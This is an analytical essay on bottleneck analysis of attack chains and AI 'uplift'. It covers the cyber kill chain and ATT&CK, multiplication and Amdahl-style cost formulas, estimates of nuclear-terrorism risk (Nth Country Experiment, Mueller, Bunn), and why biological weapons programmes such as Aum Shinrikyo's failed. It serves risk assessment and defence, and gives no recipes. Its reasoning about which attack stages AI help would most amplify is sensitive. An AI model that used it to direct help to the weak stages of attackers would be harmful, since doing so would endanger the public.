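# Bottleneck analysis of attack chains: which step limits attackers, and when AI help matters

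## Attack chains, bottlenecks and the arithmetic of uplift

An attack chain is the ordered series of stages that an attacker must complete before an attack does harm. To steal a company's data, for instance, an intruder has to choose a target, get into the network, find the files and copy them out, and a failure at any stage leaves the intruder with nothing. Bottleneck analysis identifies the stage that limits attackers most. Defenders care about this stage because a small budget is most effective where attackers already struggle. It also affects how much people should worry about misuse of a new AI model, because AI help may change a great deal at the stage where most attempts fail but very little at a stage that attackers already find easy.

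Analysts use "uplift" to mean the improvement AI gives an attacker over what they could do with search engines, textbooks and other tools. People often claim that uplift matters only at the bottleneck. Whether that is true depends on the meaning of "bottleneck", which has at least three senses, each with its own formula.

### Three chains

The idea began as a planning aid for attackers. United States military doctrine divides striking a target into six steps (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess), and the Air Force used that list to find gaps in its own surveillance and decide which systems to develop first. In *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin of the American arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin adapted the idea for defenders, drawing on intrusions that the company's incident team had observed from 2004 to 2010. They call the process a chain because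 "any one deficiency will interrupt the entire process".

The cyber kill chain has seven stages. In reconnaissance, the attacker chooses and studies a target. Weaponization packages malicious code into something deliverable, such as a document, and delivery gets the package to the victim. Exploitation sets the code running, through a software flaw or a deceived user. Installation gives the attacker a lasting foothold, and command and control opens a channel for controlling the victim's machine from outside. The last stage is actions on objectives, most often the theft of data.

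Hutchins and colleagues applied a form of bottleneck analysis to defence. They concluded from this structure that an intruder who exploits a new software flaw has made a large advance at the exploitation stage, but that the advance is "fruitless" if the intruder reuses tools or servers that defenders can already recognise and block at another stage, because the attack still fails.

The kill chain's seven stages are rather coarse, and many analysts now work with ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit. Its top level lists tactics, the goals an intruder pursues, such as initial access, persistence, privilege escalation, lateral movement (getting from one machine to others in the same network), exfiltration and impact. The catalogue for company networks now has fifteen tactics. Older studies count fourteen because MITRE split defense evasion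 into stealth and defense impairment only in April 2026, according to its *Updates* (2026). The catalogue also lists 227 techniques under these tactics as of MITRE's October release, which added some for AI-enabled attacks. ATT&CK is closer to an inventory than to a sequence like the kill chain, and many attacks use only part of it. A simple phishing scam, for example, needs no lateral movement.

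*Anticipating Biological Risk* (Batalis, 2024), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides a biological attack into two phases. Planning and design covers the idea, gathering information and, in some cases, designing a modified organism or toxin. Physical execution covers acquiring materials, handling them (experimentation, production, weaponization) and releasing the agent, which may or may not then spread. Biosecurity writers call the border between the phases the digital-to-physical transition. Batalis warns that this sequence is a simplification, since real laboratory work backtracks, repeats steps and changes order. The formulas below make the same simplification.

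### Advice and labour

AI can help with a stage in two ways. Information uplift comes from the facts, plans, explanations or advice that an AI gives its user, who still does the work. For example, a home baker whose bread will not rise describes the dough to a chatbot, learns that the water was probably too hot for the yeast, and bakes a better loaf the next day. Execution uplift comes from work that the AI does itself. For example, a choir secretary who cannot program asks an AI agent for a website with a concert calendar, and the agent has it running an hour later without the secretary needing to learn any programming.

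Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* treats that second kind of change as the important one in computer security. It says the gap between skill and ability has been shifting for decades and that AI is shifting it faster. The two kinds of help differ more sharply in biology. *AI Scientist Agents and Biosecurity*, a position paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that debates about biological misuse conflate "informational assistance" with the ability to carry out science. It says AI agents are getting good at long-range planning and at running robotic or software-driven workflows, but still struggle with hand skills at the bench, ambiguous physical results and open-ended troubleshooting. Much of what they struggle with is tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and mentoring and which written instructions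 do not fully convey.

If the paper is right, AI lowers the barriers more for some attackers than for others. A lone novice with a chatbot gets advice, while a well-funded group with automated equipment can also get labour. The position paper's near-term concern is with such groups. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from a consortium of AI companies, raises the related concern that an agent and a specialised biological tool may together have capabilities that testing each one separately would miss.

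So we need to ask whether each stage of a chain limits the attacker and whether the kind of help available applies to that stage. Some arithmetic helps answer the first question.

### Multiplying probabilities

Give every stage a step probability, the chance that the attacker completes it given success at all the earlier stages. The chance of end-to-end success, completion of the whole chain, is then the product of the step probabilities:

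P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Engineers call this an AND gate, because every stage has to succeed. The formula does not require the stages to be independent. As Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, it is the chain rule of probability, provided that each p is conditional on success at the earlier stages. But an attacker who has managed three hard stages is probably better than average at the fourth, so an analyst who estimates each stage separately for an average attacker will tend to get too low a product. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their own estimates neglect this correlation.

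Suppose a chain has four steps with probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.05 and 0.5. The product is 0.018, or about one success in 56 attempts.

| Step | Step probability | Largest possible improvement (1/p) | P if the step became certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 1.1 times | 0.020 |
| Second | 0.8 | 1.25 times | 0.0225 |
| Third | 0.05 | 20 times | 0.36 |
| Fourth | 0.5 | 2 times | 0.036 |

An AI model that made the first step certain would raise P only from 0.018 to 0.020. A model that raised the third step's probability of success from 0.05 to 0.25 would raise P fivefold, to 0.09, even though the third step would still be the hardest of the four.

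It is tempting to conclude that the third step carries some special weight in the formula. It doesn't. Multiply any one of the four probabilities by 1.1 and P goes up by exactly 10%, to 0.0198. An equal proportional gain is worth the same wherever it falls. What distinguishes the third step is its headroom, the room left for improvement: a step with probability p can improve by a factor of at most 1/p, because no probability exceeds 1. The first step runs out of headroom after an 11% gain. The third could in principle improve twentyfold. (Because the factors multiply, an analyst can also share out a total gain among the steps by taking logarithms.)

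The result is different if AI help adds the same number of percentage points at any step. Adding five points to the first step, from 0.9 to 0.95, raises P to 0.019, while adding five points to the third, from 0.05 to 0.10, doubles P to 0.036. A small absolute gain at step i raises P by P/pᵢ times the size of the gain, so it matters most where pᵢ is smallest. There is no general reason to expect AI help to come in equal proportions or in equal points, but people who conclude that help with a step is the most dangerous because the step is the hardest usually assume one or the other without saying so. They also assume that the model can help with that step, and room for a twentyfold improvement is no use to an attacker if the model cannot improve the step at all.

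A chain can have more than one bottleneck. In one example from Anterola and colleagues, a state-level attacker attempts a strategic compromise on a national scale. Initial access and final impact each have a step probability of 0.10, and the steps between them range from 0.80 to 0.90, so the chance that the whole attack succeeds is 0.004. An AI model that perfected initial access would raise that tenfold, to about 0.04, but the last step would be as hard as before. Perfecting both steps would raise it to about 0.4. The probabilities are the researchers' illustrative estimates, but whenever two steps are equally hard, it makes little sense to say that uplift matters only at "the" bottleneck.

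### Counting the cost

Some stages almost never defeat a competent attacker but still take months or a lot of money. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind use "bottleneck" largely in this sense in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025). They mean a stage that presents significant hurdles to the attacker, judged by time, effort, knowledge and how well the work scales. They argue that the main risk of frontier AI in cyberattacks is a sharp drop in the time, money and skill needed for stages that used to be slow, expensive or highly skilled. For example, finding an unknown software flaw can take an expert months, which has kept complex attacks in the hands of well-resourced groups.

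Let s be a stage's cost share, the fraction of the attack's total time or money that the stage consumes. If AI speeds the stage up by a factor k, the cost that remains, as a fraction of the original, is

(1 − s) + s/k

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law, which describes how much faster a program runs when one part of it is sped up. Suppose an attack needs 100 days of work in four stages of 60, 25, 10 and 5 days. Making the longest stage ten times faster cuts the total to 46 days, while doing the same for the shortest stage cuts it only to 95.5. Even an AI that did the shortest stage instantly would save only five days, because speeding up a stage can't save more time than the stage takes.

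Here, unlike in the probability formula, the same proportional gain is worth more at some stages than at others. Halving the 60-day stage saves 30 days, while halving the 5-day stage saves two and a half. Help at the shorter stages still counts, though. Halving all three of them saves the attacker 20 days, two thirds of what halving the longest stage saves. Because nothing in the formula changes abruptly at a particular threshold, any line between stages that are bottlenecks and stages that are not, such as the 10% cost rule in Google DeepMind's costing of thirteen cyberattacks, is a matter of judgement.

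The formula adds up the work in each stage. This total equals the attack's calendar time only if the stages happen one after another. If two people work on two stages at once, shortening the quicker stage may not make the attack finish any sooner.

### The slowest stage

That last case leads to the third sense, throughput. Think of an operation that runs the same chain over and over, with separate people or machines at every stage. Its output is the capacity of its slowest stage:

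output = the smallest of c₁, c₂, …, cₙ

A bottling line that can fill 500 bottles an hour, cap 200 and box 350 produces 200 bottles an hour. Doubling the filling speed doesn't change that. For a line like this, the slogan that only help at the bottleneck raises output is exactly right.

Economists call this a Leontief structure, after Wassily Leontief. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and Immorlica, 2026) uses it to model firms that hand parts of their production to AI. In attacks, the bottleneck that commentators mention most often is the human. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes human involvement as a bottleneck in cyberattacks and says that full automation would remove it, letting attackers operate at much greater scale. A person who has to approve each decision can supervise only a limited number of intrusions at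 once, however fast the software works between approvals.

The slogan holds, though, only as long as nobody can move between stages. If one worker does the filling, capping and boxing alone, each at the same speed as before, the time per bottle is the sum of the three task times, so the cost formula applies again. The worker finishes about 101 bottles an hour. Doubling the filling speed, which did nothing for the factory's output, raises the lone worker's by 11%, to about 113 an hour, because the time saved on filling can be spent on capping.

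Much of the disagreement over uplift away from the bottleneck seems to be about this. A criminal business with a fixed crew at each stage is near the factory end, while one person doing everything is near the other, where every hour saved can go to the hard part. An attacker limited by skill is in a different position, because spare hours help with a step only if practice or repeated attempts can get the attacker through it.

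In Demirer and colleagues' model of ordinary businesses, firms gain more from AI when the steps it can do are adjacent. A firm can even benefit from giving AI a step that people do better, if that step belongs to an unbroken run of automated ones. If attackers reason the same way, you can't predict which stages they will automate from a list of the stages at which AI outperforms people, or how much they will gain from the number of those stages.

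### Other ways through, and bottlenecks that move

So far each stage has had a single way through it. Often there are several. An intruder can get into a network by deceiving an employee or by exploiting a software flaw, and needs only one of the two to work. If the first route succeeds with probability a and the second with probability b, and they succeed or fail independently, the step probability is

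1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

since the step fails only when both routes fail. Anterola and colleagues use this form, an OR gate, for initial access. With a and b both at 0.3 the step probability is 0.51. A defender who blocks one route completely brings it down to 0.3 and no lower. The independence assumption flatters the attacker somewhat: if an alert victim would foil both routes together, having two adds little, and in the extreme case the step probability stays at 0.3.

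A single defensive measure therefore breaks the chain only if it closes every route through its stage. In an example from Hutchins and colleagues, the same group of intruders tries three times in seven months. In December the defenders block delivery and discover a software flaw that nobody had patched. In March the group uses the same flaw with new packaging and a new delivery path, and gets past the defences that had worked in December, but a block at another stage stops it. By June the defenders have put blocks at a series of stages, from weaponization to command and control, so the group would have to change almost everything at once.

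Alternative routes also shrink uplift. Suppose AI doubles the chance of success on one route from 0.3 to 0.6. If that is the attacker's only route, the step probability doubles. If a second route already works with probability 0.9, the step probability rises only from 0.93 to 0.96. Much of the argument over chatbots and biological information is about whether people already have another good route. Batalis notes that much of what a chatbot offers is already available in laboratory guides, scientific papers and videos. The same chatbot gives much more uplift to someone who can't use those sources than to someone who can, because it may be their only route.

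Repeated attempts at a step raise the chance of success in the same way as additional routes. An attacker who can try a step m times, with an independent chance p each time, succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ. If p = 0.05, twenty tries raise the chance to 64%. Whether a low probability is a real barrier therefore depends on the consequences of failure, which can range from a lost afternoon to the loss of scarce material or police attention.

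Easing a bottleneck far enough makes another stage the bottleneck. In the four-step chain, raising the third step's success probability from 0.05 to 0.6 raises P from 0.018 to 0.216. The fourth step, at 0.5, is then the least likely to succeed, and further work on the third can raise P by at most another factor of 1.7. In the 100-day attack, a tenfold speed-up cuts the 60-day stage to 6 days and the total to 46, so the stage that used to take a quarter of the time now takes more than half. On the bottling line, doubling the capping speed to 400 raises output only to 350, because boxing becomes the limit.

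This complicates measuring uplift, because help away from the bottleneck can have no effect for years and then raise output all at once. On the bottling line, speeding up boxing from 350 to 1,000 adds no output while capping runs at 200. If someone then fixes capping, output can jump to 500, the limit set by filling, instead of 350. Demirer and colleagues find something similar for firms, where the returns to better AI need not rise smoothly and can follow the J-curve that economists know from other new technologies, in which gains come late. A test that finds no uplift today is evidence about today's bottleneck. It gives much weaker grounds for confidence about the next model, particularly if the test covered a single stage.

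### From the chain to expected harm

The success rate of one attempt is only part of what matters to potential victims. For each type of attack, Anterola and colleagues write

expected harm = attempts × P × harm per success

and then add up the types. They allocate an estimated 500 billion dollars a year of worldwide cybercrime damage in this way. Phishing for account credentials gets 80 million attempts a year, a success rate of 0.10 and 10,000 dollars of harm per success, which comes to 80 billion dollars. Strategic national-scale compromise gets 12 attempts, the same success rate of 0.10, and 10 billion dollars of harm per success, which comes to 12 billion. The researchers chose the entries so that they would add up to the total, so the split is an illustration and should not count as a finding. It does show how two attacks with the same P can differ in everything else.

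The three senses of "bottleneck" affect different terms in this formula. A hard step lowers P, while an expensive or slow stage mostly lowers the number of attempts, because an attacker with a given amount of money and time can make fewer of them. Rodriguez and colleagues likewise distinguish between capability uplift, which lets more people launch sophisticated attacks, and throughput uplift, which raises the scale and speed of attacks. Since the terms multiply, doubling the attempts raises expected harm as much as doubling P does, and analysts who look only for the hardest step will miss that increase.

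*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) tries to estimate all the terms together. The group, led from the French non-profit SaferAI, built models of nine kinds of cyberattack and split the number of attempts into the number of attackers and the attempts each one makes. Nine security experts estimated the effect of AI for one model, and language models playing the part of experts did so for the other eight. Each term contributed to the increase in risk in some scenarios, but none accounted for most of it. Of the fourteen ATT&CK tactics at the time, execution, initial access and impact had the highest estimated uplift. The researchers advise against using their exact figures for decisions, and the human experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. This disagreement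 matters because the number of attempts may be the term that AI changes most. Anterola and colleagues suggest that, with full automation, the volume of attacks could come to depend on what AI can do rather than on how many people want to attack.

The terms also affect each other, and a rise in one can lower another. AI may draw less skilled people into difficult kinds of attack, where most of them will fail. Suppose 100 skilled attempts have a success rate of 0.10, and AI brings in 100 newcomers with a success rate of 0.02. The average success rate falls from 0.10 to 0.06, but the number of successful attacks rises from ten to twelve.

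## Nuclear terrorism: design knowledge, fissile material and twenty multiplied steps

To carry out a nuclear attack, a terrorist group would need to acquire fissile material (highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction), build a working bomb and get it to a target. No group has ever done this, so there is no record of how often attackers fail at each stage. Analysts have had to guess. Some think an attack within ten years is more likely than not, while others put a single attempt's chance of success at one in several billion. The design stage has at least been tested in an experiment.

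### The Nth Country Experiment

In the spring of 1964, the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, a designer of US nuclear weapons, asked two young physicists to design one without using classified information. The laboratory called the project the Nth Country Experiment. France had become the fourth nuclear power in 1960, and officials were worried about the countries that would follow. The National Security Archive (2025), an American research group that gets official records declassified, has published redacted versions of the project's reports.

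David Dobson and David Pipkorn had just finished their doctorates. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019), the three had little or no experience of nuclear physics. They could read anything in the open literature and ask the laboratory for unclassified computing and technical help, but they had to avoid classified information. They still held security clearances, because American law treated any weapon design they produced as secret from the start. They communicated with their supervising committee only in writing, in case a facial expression revealed something.

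Dobson and Selden's task was to design a weapon with a "militarily significant" yield that would give a small nation some weight in foreign affairs. The laboratory expected this to take a year, but it took nearly three years and about three person-years of work. Nobody built the device, but the design went through a "hypothetical test" in April 1967. The two then spent months briefing officials around the country before James Frank, a veteran weapons designer who edited the project's summary report, told them that the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the scale of Hiroshima. The reasoning behind that verdict is still classified.

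Analysts took the result to mean that fissile material, not design knowledge, was the bottleneck for a country that wanted the bomb. The design had taken three person-years, while the project estimated that the plants for producing the material would cost about 60 million dollars, plus 10 million a year to run, and need several hundred staff.

But the experiment covered a single stage, on paper, with one unusually good team. Asked at a briefing whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank thought not, since these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. The team also assumed that their imaginary country had laboratories and factories to build what they drew. A terrorist group would have to do without those, and, as the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) notes, it would probably have nobody with the tacit knowledge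 that comes from having made such a weapon before. Selden himself later thought that terrorists could manage it if they were "really technically savvy" and had a lot of resources. American intelligence estimates in 1976, 1977 and 1986 went further, concluding that a few groups were already capable of making a bomb and that an attack was unlikely because of the groups' own behaviour, which would make the number of attempts the limiting factor.

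### One chance in a million

In *Atomic Obsession* (2010), the political scientist John Mueller argued that people who worried about nuclear terrorism judged each step of a plot "not impossible" and mistakenly concluded that the whole plot was a real danger. He listed twenty barriers to the plot most analysts considered likeliest, in which a group obtains highly enriched uranium and builds its own bomb. The group must, among other things, find a poorly guarded source, keep insiders and smugglers loyal, assemble a skilled team unnoticed, and produce a device that works.

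Mueller then gave the terrorists a 50% chance of passing each of the twenty barriers, which he regarded as absurdly generous. Their chance of passing all twenty would be one in 1,048,576. With a one in three chance at each barrier, which he thought somewhat more realistic, it would be one in 3,486,784,401. He called the exercise tentative and perhaps only illustrative, and told readers who distrusted such numbers to skip it.

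### 29% in a decade

Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security researcher at Harvard, also multiplied estimates in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism* (2006). He supposed that two groups in the world were willing and able to try to acquire a nuclear weapon or the material for one, and that each had a 30% chance per year of making a serious attempt, which comes to an average of six attempts a decade.

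An attempt could take one of four forms: theft by outsiders, theft with the help of insiders, purchase on the black market, or a gift from a state. The chance of success ranged from 0.05 for the gift to 0.3 for the insider theft. Weighted by how often groups would choose each form, the average is 0.20. A group that had the material would then have a 0.4 chance of turning it into a working bomb and a 0.7 chance of delivering and detonating it. So the chance that one attempt ends in an explosion is

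0.20 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.056

or about one in 18, and the chance of at least one explosion in six attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.056)⁶ = 0.29

Bunn offered these figures as one plausible set and invited readers to substitute their own. The attempt rate is among the easiest to question. He counted three to six known attempts in the previous fifteen years, which for two groups is 10 to 20% a year each, but used 30% to allow for undetected attempts. With the lower rates, the formula gives a chance of 11 to 21% per decade. With the 30% rate, halving his estimates for both acquiring the material and building the bomb gives 8%.

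### Why the answers differ so much

Some of the gap arises because Mueller's number is for a single attempt by a single group, while Bunn's is for the whole world over ten years. The table assumes six attempts for Mueller's chain, the same as for Bunn's. The typical step probability for Bunn's chain is the geometric mean of its three steps.

| Estimate | Steps | Typical step probability | One attempt succeeds | At least one success in six attempts |
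|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mueller, even odds | 20 | 0.50 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 1 in 175,000 |
| Mueller, one in three | 20 | 0.33 | 1 in 3.5 billion | 1 in 580 million |
| Bunn | 3 | 0.38 | 1 in 18 | 29% |

Repeated attempts and the second group raise Bunn's figure only about fivefold, which doesn't close the gap with Mueller's. By Mueller's reckoning, even a hundred attempts, with even odds at each of the twenty steps, would have less than a one in 10,000 chance of producing a single success. Repetition matters much more when each attempt has a sizeable chance of success. An NDU Press article (2018) calculates that a 10% annual risk comes to 99.5% over fifty years. Alternative routes explain even less of the gap. If Bunn's groups always chose the route with the best odds, the chance of acquiring the material would rise from 0.20 to 0.30. Mueller's figure leaves out stolen weapons and gifts from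 states, but he and most of the people he was arguing with thought those less likely anyway.

Nearly all of the difference between the two estimates comes from the number of steps. Bunn gives the group less than a 50% chance of passing a typical step. Applying Mueller's "generous" 50% to Bunn's three stages would give one in eight, more than double Bunn's own 0.056. Mueller's twenty barriers would multiply out to 0.056 only if the group had an 87% chance of passing a typical barrier.

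Splitting a stage into smaller steps should not change the chance of getting through it. If a stage has a probability of 0.5 and an analyst splits it into two equally hard halves, each half should get about 0.71. Giving each half 0.5 wrongly cuts the chance to 0.25. Mueller remarks that one of his barriers could just as well have been three. Counting it as three, each at even odds, would have changed his answer from one in a million to one in four million.

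The other large issue is whether the barriers are independent. Suppose half of all groups are competent and have a 0.9 chance of clearing any barrier, while the other half are hopeless and have a 0.1 chance. An analyst who considers each barrier separately will estimate a 0.5 chance of clearing it, and multiplying twenty of these gives one in a million. The true chance is half of 0.9²⁰, about 0.06, or one in 16. Most of the hopeless groups fail early, so the average chance of success among the remaining groups rises from 0.5 at the first barrier to 0.82 at the second and 0.89 at the third.

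Mueller tried to pick barriers that were effectively independent. He conceded that some were linked, but argued that even a thousandfold correction would leave one chance in 3.5 million. In the imaginary case, though, the correction is more than sixty-thousandfold. More than half of his barriers also depend on loyalty, secrecy or escaping notice, and a group that is good at keeping quiet in one place is probably good at it in others. Links between barriers can also hurt the attacker. In Mueller's example, a group that recruits for loyalty over skill is harder to catch but worse at building a bomb.

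Both chains also assume that any failure ends the attempt. Some failures would, such as a visit from the police, but others would only delay it, as when a recruit says no. If each of Mueller's twenty barriers allowed one independent second try, the chance of passing each would rise from 0.5 to 0.75, and the chance of passing all of them would rise from about one in a million to about one in 315.

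### Cautious guesses, multiplied

The effect of caution also compounds over a long chain. Suppose the true probability of each of twenty steps is 0.8, and an analyst who doesn't want to exaggerate the danger writes 0.7 every time. Each guess seems reasonable, but the product is about 14 times too low. With three steps, it would be only 1.5 times too low. Guessing slightly high at every step causes a similarly large error in the other direction. A long chain therefore doesn't always understate the risk, but it will if the analyst treats low numbers as the safe choice.

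One remedy is to multiply a few neighbouring steps together and check whether the result is believable for that part of the plot. Mueller's barriers include five that the group must get past while building the bomb, such as avoiding serious manufacturing problems and preventing leaks by team members. If each has even odds, the group has about a 3% chance of getting past all five. Bunn estimated a 40% chance for the whole process of turning material into a bomb. People can debate these two estimates more usefully than a list of twenty 50% guesses. Where a chain can be run for real, measuring how often it succeeds is a better check. In a simulated company network, the calculated and measured chances of a full attack differed about sevenfold.

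There is still a good case for Mueller's approach, because multiplying is the right response to an argument that stops at "each step is possible". He cites the analyst Michael Levi, who points out that a group with a very favourable 80% chance of passing each of ten barriers has only about a one in ten chance of passing them all, and might not try. That would reduce the number of attempts, which Bunn's calculation holds fixed. The objection about slicing also fails if some of the barriers really are very hard to pass. Four steps at one in ten make the overall chance one in 10,000 even if the other sixteen are certain, and Mueller thought several of his steps were about that hard, including keeping every insider loyal throughout a long plot.

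There is not yet enough historical evidence to settle the matter. Political Violence at a Glance's *How Likely Is Nuclear Terrorism?* (2012) calls the step-by-step method "not ridiculous on its face", but says that with no data on outcomes it is nearly impossible to test one such model against another. No nuclear terrorist attack has occurred in the twenty years since Bunn's article. The chance of that was about 50% on Bunn's figures and practically 100% on Mueller's. The absence of an attack therefore favours Mueller's estimate by about two to one, which is weak evidence when the two estimates differ by a factor of at least fifty thousand.

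Downes and Hobbs (2017), in *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, conclude that nobody should put a number on the risk of nuclear terrorism. They note that Bunn's odds for the black market rest on two groups, neither of which succeeded. They also object that these models treat attackers as interchangeable groups that follow a fixed sequence with fixed odds, when terrorists in fact adapt. For example, after airports installed metal detectors, hijackings fell, but hostage-taking and assassination attempts rose and killed about as many people. Downes and Hobbs would keep the models to find out where people disagree.

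### The stage both sides pick

Mueller and Bunn disagree widely about how likely nuclear terrorism is, but they identify the same bottleneck, fissile material. Both want governments to secure it, Mueller because terrorists cannot make it themselves, and Bunn because governments know where it is until someone takes it and may never find it afterwards. In one of Bunn's scenarios, better security halves the success rate of thefts, makes black-market purchases 40% less likely to succeed and discourages a fifth of the attempts. Together these changes cut the risk per decade from 29% to 14%. A writer on the blog Arms Control Wonk (2007), who found Bunn's calculation plausible, thought another estimate of the risk was ten times too high because the material is so hard to get.

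How much an adviser could help also depends on the chain. In Bunn's, raising the building stage from 0.4 to certainty would multiply an attempt's chance of success by 2.5 and raise the risk per decade from 29% to about 60%, even though acquiring the material would still be the hardest stage. But the 0.4 covers hands-on construction as well as design, and if the Livermore result holds for terrorists, a capable group could already get much of the design from a library. In Mueller's chain at even odds, perfect help with any one barrier only doubles the chance of success, while raising ten of the twenty barriers from 0.5 to 0.75 would multiply it by 58, from one in a million to one in 18,000.

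## Biological weapons programmes: which step held them back

Several governments and at least one cult have run biological weapons programmes, and most of these disappointed their sponsors. They left a fuller record of where attackers fail than nuclear terrorism has, because no terrorist group has got far enough with a nuclear bomb to show where such a plot breaks down. Many of the organisms involved occur in nature, so the bottleneck can't be a scarce material like the fissile material in a nuclear bomb. Analysts blame a lack of skill, poor management or both, and they disagree about whether newer technology has made skill or management matter less.

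### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo grew out of a yoga studio that Shoko Asahara founded in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. Asahara first predicted an apocalypse that his followers could avert, then one that only they would survive, and finally one that they should hasten. The last change apparently followed Japan's 1990 parliamentary election, in which the cult spent millions of dollars and won very few votes. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan, some two dozen properties, and offices in three other countries. It spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological work had studied agricultural and veterinary medicine and then virology, and another senior member was a medical doctor.

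Much of what outsiders know about the biological work comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* by Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2011), a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the US Navy, and his team interviewed and corresponded with former leaders of the cult, including some on death row. The Japanese authorities had paid less attention to the biological programme because, unlike the chemical one, it seemed to have hurt nobody.

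Between 1990 and 1993, cult members released material at sites around Tokyo, including the parliament and the Imperial Palace, hoping to cause botulism or anthrax. Nobody appears to have fallen ill, not even the members who accidentally exposed themselves. In 1993, neighbours of one of the cult's buildings complained about a foul smell. The police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the cult released sarin, a nerve agent, in the Tokyo subway in 1995. That attack and an earlier sarin attack in Matsumoto killed 20 people and made thousands ill.

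In CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), an account of the study's launch, Danzig puts the contrast down to skill. Growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", he said, while someone with the right training can make a chemical agent by following a recipe. Aum's lead biologist was a virologist who lacked that feel for bacteria. The team also found management problems. The cult's top leaders ran the weapons work themselves and exaggerated its progress to please Asahara. The police were mostly lax, but their occasional interventions alarmed the leaders into shelving the programmes several times.

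If hands-on skill was the bottleneck, advice from an AI would probably have helped Aum only a little, and help with execution would have had to come from machines that could do the bench work. Advice might have done more to correct exaggerated claims about the biology programme. An outside adviser could have told Asahara that his biologists had produced nothing of use, and the cult might then have dropped biology sooner and put all its resources into chemical weapons.

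Bleek, a nonproliferation scholar who worked on the early stages of the CNAS study, agrees in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that the cult lacked tacit knowledge but doubts that any one cause explains its failure. Bleek thinks the cult most likely never obtained a dangerous form of either organism. Even if it had, it would probably have struggled to grow the organism, avoid infecting its own members, and then spread it. The CNAS team quoted a member who said one pump "spouted like a whale".

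Suppose, for illustration, that Aum had a one in ten chance of success at each of those four stages. Its chance of completing all four would have been one in 10,000, and perfect help with any one stage would have raised it only to one in 1,000. Bleek still ranks obtaining an agent as probably the greatest hurdle and spreading it as the next. But the cult practised the later stages with material that was probably harmless, so its record is only a rough guide to how it would have done with a dangerous agent.

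The cult's chemical programme provides something close to a controlled comparison. It had the same leaders, money and fear of the police, yet it killed people. Flattery and paranoia therefore can't be the whole reason the biological programme failed, and Danzig's point about skill looks stronger. The comparison has flaws, though. Danzig's team also credit the sarin programme's success to equipment and materials that anyone could buy on the open market. And the chemical programme had its own failures, since Bleek reports that the cult tried to assassinate people with several other chemical agents and failed every time.

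Bleek sees some reason to worry, because Aum's problems came as much from its own mistakes as from the difficulty of the task, and a later group might make fewer mistakes.

### Five programmes compared

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biological weapons specialist at George Mason University, compared Aum with the state programmes of the United States, the Soviet Union, Iraq and South Africa. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2015), she concludes that developing biological weapons is slow and expensive and seldom achieves the expected results, however much a government invests. Her earlier article, also called *Barriers to bioweapons* (2012), argues that having the relevant information and expertise does not guarantee a weapon.

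Part of her explanation is tacit knowledge, and she describes two kinds. People could put the first kind into words but usually pass it on only by working side by side. The second kind is too complex or too unconscious to put into words, and people acquire it through long collaboration. Both kinds belong to particular people in particular places, so a programme can lose them when people leave or the work moves. American specialists who knew how to make a foam for Trident missile warheads retired after the Cold War, and the government ran into delays and rising costs when it tried to produce the foam again in the early 2000s. Aum also lost know-how when it moved its work from Tokyo to Mount Fuji for security reasons.

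The other part is management. A programme needs its specialists to talk to one another, stay in their jobs and report failures honestly, and secrecy makes all of this harder. It also needs steady political support and money. In *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), four scholars review the book and its author, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, replies. One reviewer, the political scientist Alexander Montgomery, wished the book had a table comparing the cases. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley feared that a table would oversimplify them. The table below certainly does simplify them too much, and it draws on the roundtable.

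| Programme | What it had | What held it back, in Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's account | How far it got |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Almost three decades and full facilities for research, production and testing | Low priority, repeated reorganisation, poor coordination | Working weapons that did not suit the military |
| Soviet Union | Even more money, staff and facilities | Secrecy, political interference, isolated teams, faked results | Working weapons, but none based on genetically engineered agents |
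| Iraq | A reasonably strong scientific base at the start | Party loyalists in place of scientists, violence, secrecy | No working weapon |
| South Africa | Freedom from political and military control | A director who used the programme's resources for personal gain | Failed before weaponization |
| Aum Shinrikyo | Millions of dollars and a stable base | Staff chosen for loyalty, lost know-how, no state support | Failed before weaponization |

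The Soviet biological weapons programme began 20 years before the American one, but by the 1960s the two had achieved about as much as each other. After signing the 1972 treaty that banned biological weapons, the Soviet Union greatly expanded its programme in secret, yet over the next two decades it failed to produce a weapon from a genetically engineered agent. Some facility directors did good work, but their methods didn't spread because the programme kept its teams apart.

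Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doesn't place the bottleneck at any one stage, and in her reply to the reviewers she writes that looking at individual stages "can only produce a distorted picture" of an actor's chances. Multiplying step probabilities is consistent with her view if management affects every step at once. Suppose a chain has six steps, none weaker than the others, and better management raises each one's probability of success from 0.5 to 0.8. Each step improves by a factor of only 1.6, but the chance of completing the chain rises from 1.6% to 26%, almost seventeenfold.

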